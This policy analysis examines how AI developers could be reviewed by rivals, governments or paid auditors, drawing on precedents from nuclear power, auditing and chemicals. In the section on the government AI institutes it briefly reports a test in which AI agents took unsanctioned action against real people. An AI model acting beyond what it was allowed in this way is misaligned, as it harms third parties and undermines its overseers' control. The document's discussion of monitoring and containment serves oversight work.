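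In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The companies colluded in technical meetings, and Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement. A common minimum for AI tests could become a maximum in the same way, especially if developers discussed how little they each meant to do. The terms of reference should state that every participant is free to do more than the minimum.

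Simply exchanging information can also be illegal if it helps competitors coordinate. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, proposes that the authorities presume an exchange is lawful if the information is routine rather than strategic, historical rather than current, and aggregated rather than specific to one company. A finding that Larkfield skipped a test last year is historical, and it need not be strategic if the details are chosen carefully. But it has to name Larkfield to be useful, so a peer review would fall outside this presumption and need its own justification.

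A review scheme would have a fairly good case under antitrust law as long as it examined only past conduct. Telling customers whether a company kept its promises helps them choose between products, and the company remains free to decide what to release and when. An agreement to delay releases would remove that freedom. The table gives a rough estimate of the risk from each activity a scheme might include.

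| What the developers do | Legal risk | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether Larkfield kept a promise that it made on its own | Fairly low | Cover only past conduct and publish the findings |
| Agree on a minimum number of safety tests | Moderate, since the rule may exclude small companies or become a ceiling | Let any developer help draft it, and leave all of them free to do more |
| Tell each other their release dates | High | Give the dates only to the secretariat |
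| Agree not to release a model that fails a shared test | High, and possibly illegal per se in the United States | Ask a legislature to impose the duty |
| Agree not to deal with a company that has a bad review | High, since it may be a group boycott | Let each customer decide alone |

Checking a developer against its own promises is therefore safer than checking it against a common minimum. A common minimum would still be useful, but it should cover tests and records. Rules about when to withhold a model are better left to each developer's framework or to the law, since, as Felstead points out, companies that obey a statute are not conspiring.

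### What developers already share

Developers already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

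By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers. The International Center for Law & Economics, citing Bloomberg, adds that the companies were unsure how much they could legally tell each other.

This experience would be useful to a review scheme, since the companies have had to agree on confidentiality and decide who may receive a warning. But they have a strong reason to warn each other, because they all lose when an outsider attacks or copies their models. Reporting that a fellow member broke its safety framework is a different task, and the Forum's agreement does not call for it.

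Lawyers' caution probably limits even the friendlier exchanges. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say in private that their companies' lawyers are a central reason they don't collaborate more. This is a convenient excuse for a company that would rather not share. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, so the law evidently allows some collaboration.

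### Requests for an exemption

The legal position became less clear in late 2024, when the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidance, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank. In response, the institute asked for a safe harbour for AI safety and cybersecurity, meaning a set of conditions under which companies could be confident that their cooperation was legal.

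Some legislators preferred an antitrust exemption. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks, a Republican, and Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill in July to protect developers that share information about threats. Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). An exemption limited to sharing information about threats would cover much of what the Frontier Model Forum does, but probably not a review of whether Larkfield kept its promises.

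The subject drew much more attention on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that there was no need to wait for one, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI then confirmed that it was already working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

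On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, over an alleged agreement to improve their products more slowly. They are seeking triple damages on behalf of subscribers nationwide. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the companies' public statements and don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk.

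The lawsuit concerns a slowdown, so it would not settle whether a review of past conduct is legal. The plaintiffs have to prove that an agreement exists, which may be difficult if their only evidence is essays and social media posts. Developers that joined a peer review, by contrast, would have signed an agreement, so any case against them would depend on whether that agreement restrained trade.

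The Trump administration has been unsympathetic to AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in a personal capacity that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson thinks they are asking for barriers against new competitors. The administration has also called the request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose a different structure for safety talks.

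Ferguson's concern also applies to peer review. If a review costs 2 million dollars, Larkfield would spend 0.02 per cent of its 10 billion dollars in annual revenue on it, while a start-up with 50 million in revenue would spend 4 per cent. A scheme that covered only models trained with very large amounts of computing power would exempt most small companies.

Antitrust specialists seem to favour guidance from the authorities over an exemption. In November 2026, most expert contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anti-competitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that a standards organisation could work within existing law. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than is often assumed in the debate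 (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

The founders of a peer review could ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. They would have to describe exactly who would see which information and what would happen after a finding, which they should write down anyway. A favourable letter would reassure company lawyers, but it would not stop subscribers or a state attorney general from suing.

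Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon face these questions. They had discussed a joint standards body even before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they now hope to launch one by early 2027 without government oversight. If the three write the criteria alone and a smaller developer then fails to meet them, it could make much the same complaint as Hydrolevel. The three companies could defend themselves better if smaller developers had helped write the criteria and someone other than a competitor had signed the finding.

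## How rivals have reviewed one another in other industries

Competitors in other industries have supervised one another, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would under peer review. American nuclear operators, audit firms and chemical manufacturers have all tried it, with very different results.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost its cooling and partly melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident frightened the public and led to new rules for every operator, including those that had run their plants well. By the end of the year, the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants.

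Roughly every two years, INPO sends about 20 people to each plant. Some are INPO staff, and others are on loan from other companies' plants. They spend about two weeks watching crews at work, reading maintenance records and questioning managers. A visitor who has run a reactor can recognise a bad habit that breaks no rule, such as ignoring an alarm.

INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but reveals them to the industry's chief executives at a closed annual meeting, so the head of a company with a poorly rated plant has to sit among colleagues who know about it. The operators' mutual insurer also considers the rating when setting premiums. Devanney, an engineer who blogs about nuclear power, thinks it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

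The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, inspects plants itself and can shut them down. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), INPO had by then twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

INPO has sometimes needed this support. For years it criticised the managers of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, but too little changed. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the plant's owner, blaming its senior management. The company's two top executives left in 1988.

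American plants have become much more reliable since INPO began. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's trade association, reports that safety and reliability also improved consistently between about 2000 and 2020. It credits INPO, the NRC and the operators' own safety culture. These causes are hard to separate because the operators all joined INPO at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, describes this as a common problem in studying concentrated industries.

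INPO has also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick. Neither INPO's teams nor the NRC's inspectors had noticed the corrosion.

### Why nuclear operators are a favourable case

A reviewer from a nuclear plant in Georgia has little to gain by harming a plant in Ohio, because the two companies mostly sell electricity in different regions. The reviewer also finds few secrets worth stealing, since a handful of manufacturers supplied nearly all the reactors. The group is small enough for the chief executives to know one another. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* puts INPO's membership at 27 and describes the ample authority the industry gave INPO to pressure individual members.

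The operators also share the cost of any accident whose damage exceeds the plant's own insurance of about 500 million dollars. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every operator in the country then has to contribute up to about 166 million dollars for each of its reactors. A company with ten reactors could owe about 1.66 billion dollars, in instalments, for an accident at another company's plant. The NRC's 2021 report to Congress on the act calls these payments retrospective premiums.

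Nuclear operators' shared liability for accidents dates from 1975, four years before INPO was founded. Devanney writes that the operators realised only "belatedly", after Three Mile Island, that they were insuring each other. Shared liability gave them a reason to inspect one another, but they seem to have needed an accident to act on it.

### Auditors who reviewed each other

An audit firm checks a company's accounts so that investors can trust them, although the company chooses and pays the firm. After scandals in the 1970s, American auditors agreed to regulate themselves, partly to avoid legislation. Their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), set up a section whose members underwent a peer review every three years. About 1,200 firms belonged by 2001, including nearly all the auditors of listed companies, according to the Public Oversight Board's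 *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002).

Reviewers interviewed the audit firm's staff and read the working papers from a sample of its audits. They then published one of four opinions: clean, unmodified with some significant weaknesses, modified, or adverse. The firm usually chose another audit firm to review it, but the AICPA banned reciprocal reviews, so a firm couldn't review its own reviewer.

In late 2001 Deloitte & Touche had almost finished reviewing Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms. Then Enron, an energy company that Andersen audited, announced that it would have to correct more than four years of accounts. Deloitte extended its review to other audits by the Houston office responsible for Enron. It did not examine the Enron audits, because the programme's rules typically excluded audits involved in lawsuits.

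Deloitte reviewed Andersen and gave it a favourable opinion, with a letter of comments. In January 2002, the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review* reported that Andersen called this "the most extensive peer review in the firm's history". Days later, Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and by the end of the year it had stopped auditing listed companies.

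Deloitte's opinion may have been correct by the programme's own standards. The Public Oversight Board, which supervised the reviews, explained that an unmodified opinion covered a firm's quality controls and gave no assurance about any individual audit. The opinion therefore gave Enron's investors no assurance about that company's audit. The Board's staff had spent about 700 hours overseeing this review and agreed with the result.

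The Board had five members from outside the profession, but audit firms' dues funded its work. In January 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, announced that PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 breaches of the rules on auditors' independence among its own staff. The Board began checking whether other large firms had the same problem. That May, the AICPA section stopped funding these reviews.

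The Board then tried a more limited version. It requested documents from the firms in July 2001 and still hadn't received them six months later. *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, notes that self-regulators couldn't subpoena records or witnesses. The Board voted to disband in January 2002, after the SEC planned a new regulator without consulting it.

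Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act that summer, replacing peer review for auditors of listed companies with inspections by a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Fees from listed companies pay for the PCAOB, and its inspectors may not work for an audit firm. The board inspects the largest firms every year. Peer review continues for audits of private companies.

### Whether the auditors' opinions were informative

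Critics of the old programme suspected that reviewers did each other favours. In *The credibility of self-regulation*, Hilary and Lennox (2005) tested whether clients still learned something from the reviewers' opinions. They collected 1,001 opinions from 1997 to 2003 and counted how many listed clients each audit firm gained and lost in the 12 months after each opinion.

| Opinion | Audit firms | Average net change in clients |
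|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% |
| Unmodified, with at least one significant weakness | 507 | −0.3% |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% |

Hilary and Lennox found no such pattern in the 12 months before the opinions, which suggests that clients were reacting to them and not just to a firm's existing reputation. Clients also responded to weaknesses they couldn't have seen for themselves, such as poor internal controls, but not to weaknesses they could see. Firms with clean opinions were less likely to have clients that the SEC had pursued over misleading accounts.

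Reviewers were harsher on firms they competed with. Two firms counted as competitors if both were national firms or if they had offices near each other. Competitors may have exaggerated faults, or other reviewers may have been too kind. Hilary and Lennox read every reviewed firm's letter of response and found none that disagreed with its review, which makes exaggeration less likely. Because reciprocal reviews were banned, a firm also could not retaliate by giving its reviewer a harsh review in return. The threat of such retaliation was the main reason for silence in the earlier example of Wexcombe and Larkfield.

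These results may not apply to the largest firms. Half the firms in the sample had 25 staff or fewer, and only seven were national. A handful of rich AI developers would have more in common with Andersen and Deloitte than with a local accountant whose clients have few other ways to judge quality.

Other studies disagree about whether peer reviews identify weak auditors. Casterella and colleagues, cited in Lennox and Pittman's *Auditing the auditors* (2010), used an insurer's data and found that firms with bad peer reviews tended to overwork their staff and accept risky clients. But Gunny and Zhang found that PCAOB reports, unlike peer reviews, helped to identify auditors whose clients had less reliable earnings figures.

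Lennox and Pittman also found evidence that audit firms shopped for lenient reviewers. Of 26 firms that had received a modified or adverse opinion, 18 (69 per cent) changed reviewer the next time, compared with 32 per cent of other firms. An AI scheme could prevent this by having the secretariat assign reviewers. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors.

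### What the change to public inspection lost

After PCAOB inspections replaced peer review, clients no longer seemed to react to the reports on audit firms. Lennox and Pittman examined 545 PCAOB reports issued up to 2007 and found no sign that their contents affected which firms gained or lost clients. A PCAOB report lists serious faults in individual audits but gives the firm no overall grade. By law, the PCAOB also keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm addresses them within 12 months. Lennox and Pittman attribute the difference to these two omissions, since peer reviewers had published both kinds of information.

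The PCAOB apparently used the old peer review opinions to inspect the most heavily criticised firms first. Of the firms it inspected in 2004 that had a previous peer review, 12 per cent had received a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 3 per cent of those inspected in 2005 and none in the next two years. Many firms left the peer review programme once PCAOB inspections began, and those with modified or adverse opinions were the most likely to leave.

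Lennox and Pittman measured what clients learned, not the quality of audits. The PCAOB may have improved audits by making firms correct faults in private. Lennox and Pittman also describe a set of 316 reports on small firms, in which 22 inspections led a client to correct its published accounts. An AI review could keep more of the benefits of both systems if inspectors independent of the developers published an overall grade and described any faults in how a developer tests its models.

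### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls later showed that most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so every company had a stake in the others' behaviour. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members, about 180 by the late 1990s, to adopt it.

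The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, required ongoing reductions in waste without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association hadn't expelled anyone for failing to comply.

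King and Lenox (not the Lennox of the audit studies) tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports that factories must file with the federal government on their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996.

To compare very different plants, the study gave more weight to chemicals for which a smaller spill would trigger an emergency report. A pound of one of the most dangerous chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. The study then measured how far each plant's releases were above or below an estimate of what was normal for its size and branch of the industry. A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

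The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same branches. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made them improve faster. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain that in one of King and Lenox's models, members improved more slowly than non-members. In another, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, membership had no statistically significant effect. Few companies joined or left during the period, so the second model could have missed a modest benefit.

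Gamper-Rabindran and Finger repeated the test with 2,735 plants and data up to 2001. To allow for the possibility that companies joined because their pollution was unusually hard to reduce, they predicted each company's membership partly from conditions at its other plants. Strict regulation in New Jersey, for example, might make a company more willing to join without directly changing what its plant in Louisiana released.

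The study found no reduction in pollution from membership on average. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 per cent higher than that of comparable non-members, a gap slightly larger than the average plant's improvement in a year. A small group of plants did seem to benefit.

King and Lenox suggest that such a programme could backfire by shielding careless companies from public pressure, because membership made them look like careful ones. An AI developer could similarly deflect public pressure by advertising that its competitors had reviewed it, even if the review was weak.

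Neither study covers the programme's later form. An industry representative replied that the industry had replaced the codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Four conditions that separate the cases

Four factors could explain much of the difference between these results: whether companies share the harm when one of them fails, what reviewers can see, what consequences a company faces after a bad review, and whether a regulator can act if the company ignores the review.

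| Condition | Nuclear operators | Audit firms before 2002 | Chemical companies before 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared harm | High: they pay for one another's accidents | Mixed: a scandal damages the profession, but rivals can win the failed firm's clients | Moderate: an accident damages the whole industry's reputation |
| Access | Teams inspect the plant and watch its staff | A sample of working papers, usually excluding audits in litigation | No outside check |
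| Consequences | Higher premiums and embarrassment among peers | Some lost clients, but rarely expulsion | Gentle pressure from the association |
| Regulator in reserve | The NRC can shut the plant | The SEC oversaw the programme, but reviewers couldn't compel evidence | Pollution laws applied, but separately from the programme |
| Record | Large improvement, with several possible causes | Informative about small firms, but gave Andersen a favourable opinion | No average reduction in pollution |

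Three industries are too few to prove that any of these conditions is necessary, but they are a reason to check which of INPO's advantages AI developers share before citing it as a precedent.

A disaster at Larkfield could bring emergency laws and lawsuits for all AI developers, but a smaller failure might simply send Larkfield's customers to Wexcombe. A law like the Price-Anderson Act would give competitors a stronger reason to report one another's faults. Suppose an accident at any one of six developers would cause $3 billion of damage, which all six had to split equally. Wexcombe would owe $500 million for an accident at Larkfield. If reporting Larkfield's skipped biology test made that accident one percentage point less likely, Wexcombe would save $5 million on average, more than the $2 million it expected to lose through retaliation. But the law would also let Larkfield pass five-sixths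 of the cost of its accidents to competitors, so adopting it without thorough inspections would be unwise.

Developers are further from meeting the condition on access. METR has worked inside several of them, but no developer has let a competitor do the same, and developers have far more valuable secrets than reactor operators. The Andersen case also suggests that a lawsuit over a release should not exempt it from review. Larkfield's lawyers would object, because plaintiffs might demand the reviewers' notes. The GAO found that the accountants' self-regulators had no legal power to keep such information confidential, and that this delayed their investigations. A legislature could protect the notes from disclosure and leave plaintiffs free to seek Larkfield's own records.

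INPO's secret ratings put pressure on nuclear plants because an insurer acts on them. Insurers have been trying to exclude AI from some policies, so a secret rating would put much less pressure on Larkfield. Publishing the grade would at least let customers respond. Some audit clients did, though three-quarters of audit firms had no net change in clients in the year after their review.

The European Commission comes closest to being a regulator that could step in if peer review failed, because it can restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. California's attorney general can seek only modest fines, and the United States has no AI regulator with powers like the NRC's. Even a strong regulator could do little about a problem it never heard about. INPO and the NRC work closely enough that they jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* on nuclear safety,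 published in 2026. By contrast, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want their joint standards body to operate without government oversight. They could still agree in advance which findings the body must report to an authority, and how long a developer has to fix a fault before the body reports it.

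## Who could review AI developers: rivals, governments or paid auditors

AI developers could review their competitors. Governments could instead review how other governments supervise developers, which would be the direct equivalent of OECD tax peer review. Developers could also report to an international organisation or hire auditors, or a public inspectorate could examine them.

### Governments reviewing governments

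If Larkfield were based in Country A, that country's regulator would read its test records. Officials from Country B would then ask whether Country A had a law requiring the biology test, staff who could judge the test and the power to act on a failure. Country B's officials would never see Larkfield's records, just as a tax reviewer never sees the software group's accounts.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed proposal for an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. To be certified, a state would need to put agreed minimum standards into law and show that it could enforce them. Most of the writers were academics, but two were Microsoft employees.

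Under one proposed set of standards, each state would license models trained with more than a trillion trillion arithmetic operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed developers and report who was training the largest models. A regulator could therefore learn about a new model from the data centre even if the developer did not report it.

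Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a similar ban on chip exports to any state whose regulation an international agency hasn't certified.

Governments often leave it to others to punish a state that breaks an agreement, because punishment also hurts the state that imposes it. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade bans a condition of certification, so that a state that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate. They acknowledge that this could make the agreement fragile, since the departure of one large market might lead others to leave.

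International bodies already review governments in aviation and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how states oversee their airlines and publishes the results, and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. The Financial Action Task Force reviews governments' defences against money laundering and keeps black and grey lists of countries with weak ones. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. They also point out that civil aviation had 23 accidents in 2019, compared with 41 in 1944, although airlines carried thousands of times more passengers in 2019.

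These figures show that such schemes can last and that governments respond to them. They are weaker evidence that the schemes work, because aircraft also improved enormously over those 75 years, and a government can comply with rules on money laundering while criminals find new ways to launder money.

### Why a trade ban might not work on the states that matter

*Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) emphasises that the most important resources for advanced AI belong to a few companies in a few countries. This makes a trade ban hard to use. Suppose country B's developers supply 2 per cent of the AI that country A's companies use, and American developers supply 80 per cent. A could ban B's models with little disruption. If the United States lost its certificate, A would have to give up most of its AI or ignore its own law. Governments faced a milder form of this problem with the global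 minimum tax, and gave American companies an exemption.

Reviewers might also find little to review in the United States, where California and New York have passed laws but no federal regulator inspects developers. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A peer review could recommend that Washington create a regulator, but could not force it to.

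Few states host leading developers, so the most important reviews would be between the United States and China. Each would have the same reasons as Wexcombe and Larkfield to go easy on the other or exaggerate its faults, and the two are also military rivals. By September 2026 their governments had only begun a dialogue on AI, according to *AISN #82*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

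Trade secrets are less of an obstacle, because Larkfield would show its records only to its own government. But Trager and colleagues point out that the people who write the standards may need to know about the latest methods. If Larkfield found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, the licensing threshold should probably drop to a tenth as well. Larkfield's government would have to explain why, which might reveal the discovery. It could recommend the lower threshold without an explanation, but other governments would have less reason to accept it.

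The scheme would cover only civilian uses of AI. Even finding out what rules apply to military AI would be difficult, because outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished rule exists. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security partly because governments often regulate them through unpublished documents.

### What the government AI institutes do now

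Several governments already have offices that test AI models. Ten of these offices or their governments belong to a network they founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the UK government announced that it would coordinate the network, which had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

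The new name fits the work. Members have jointly tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes another joint exercise on AI agents, which are systems that can plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Members worked on shared ways to test agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

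Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met companies and civil society groups in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI. The network's guidance from that month, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), calls outside evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

A peer review among governments would need this kind of shared method, since A and B can't compare their regulators' findings if the regulators test models differently. But the network's members only work together on testing models, and don't review how well each of them supervises its developers. China, which has several leading developers, isn't a member. The members also aren't neutral. In February 2026 the American standards agency, NIST (2026), wrote that its AI centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests", and other governments presumably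 do the same less openly.

Government testers can also have accidents. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which AI agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute's staff contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. Any reviewer that runs its own tests of dangerous abilities will need containment at least as strict as it expects of developers.

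In October 2026, 420 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a record of failures (*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, 2026). Organisations would have to report these failures to the body, which would eventually make them public. Governments might accept this more readily than a review of their regulators, because an incident report describes a past event and needn't include a judgement on anyone's policy.

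### Reporting to the OECD

The OECD already collects reports from AI companies under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 governments began in 2023. Since February 2025, companies have been able to voluntarily answer 39 questions, including how they test for risks, protect their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. This resembles the questionnaire in a tax review, but without the later steps. Peers don't comment on the answers, and the OECD doesn't draft findings or recommend changes for individual companies.

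In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined the first round for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They read all the reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework.

By late November 2025, 24 organisations had submitted reports, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. They included developers of general-purpose models, telephone companies and consultancies, and three had fewer than ten employees. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the framework had submitted a report. Companies can take part only if they are based in countries with certain ties to the OECD or its AI work, which limits the framework's use as a worldwide check.

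The reports are hard to compare. They range from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about a model. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, whose contents can change after the report appears. If one developer described its testing policy in three paragraphs and another linked to a model card, a reader couldn't tell which of them tested more thoroughly.

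They are also hard to verify. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations didn't clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned to do, and that they rarely gave figures such as error rates. Some large developers, which had the most to report, instead pointed readers to documents they had already published. Part of the problem was that many questions asked whether a company did something, without asking how.

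The OECD deliberately kept its questions open-ended so that very different organisations could answer them. A stricter form might have attracted fewer participants. Bogen and colleagues recommend mixing structured and open-ended questions, and stating which parts of a report an outsider has audited, when and with what result. They also suggest that governments could count a good report in a company's favour when buying AI.

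With these changes, the framework could provide the self-assessment at the start of a review. It is cheap, and the OECD has years of experience following up incomplete answers about tax. But the OECD would need governments' permission to question Larkfield's answers, and it would need staff who could recognise a bad biology test.

### Auditors and their levels of assurance

Auditors could have much better access than the OECD because a company can agree by contract to show them confidential material. Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing", in which outside experts verify a developer's claims about safety and security. They would also compare the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including its use of unreleased models and how it makes decisions.

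Their proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. A tax-style review would be narrower because it would cover only Larkfield's promises. If Larkfield had promised nothing about addiction, the review would have nothing to check on that subject, but an auditor could still find Larkfield's practices poor.

Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

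- **Level 1** is the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for developers of advanced AI.
- **Level 2** requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
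- **Levels 3 and 4** would take even less on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

For example, at level 1 an auditor might test Larkfield's latest model and accept its log of earlier tests. At level 2, the auditor might also interview the testers and compare the log with payment records. Only a level 4 audit could show with confidence that Larkfield hadn't hidden an unfavourable result. Stating the level would make it harder for Larkfield to present a brief check as a full investigation. The favourable review of Enron's auditor carried no such label for investors.

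Many of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations could gain business from it. But the proposal would also put auditors under the supervision of a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

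### The White House Accord

Six companies have since promised to hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord has four commitments. The accord set no dates for them, but the companies agreed to a timetable in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The December list of companies has SpaceX in place of xAI.

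| Commitment | What it involves | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
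| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

This goes further than a tax review in one respect, because an auditor who assesses whether controls work has to look beyond procedural compliance. Larkfield's auditor could check whether the monitoring was switched on and whether it would catch a model trying to break out of a test.

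But the companies can ignore the timetable because the accord creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". It mentions that laws may eventually make sense, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. The findings go to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish them.

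The accord also doesn't define a qualified auditor, independence or a conflict of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Suppose Larkfield hires a consultancy on 31 December to spend two weeks checking controls it helped to design, while Wexcombe gives an experienced team a year's access to its offices. Both companies would meet the deadline, and a customer told only that each has an external auditor couldn't tell how the audits differed.

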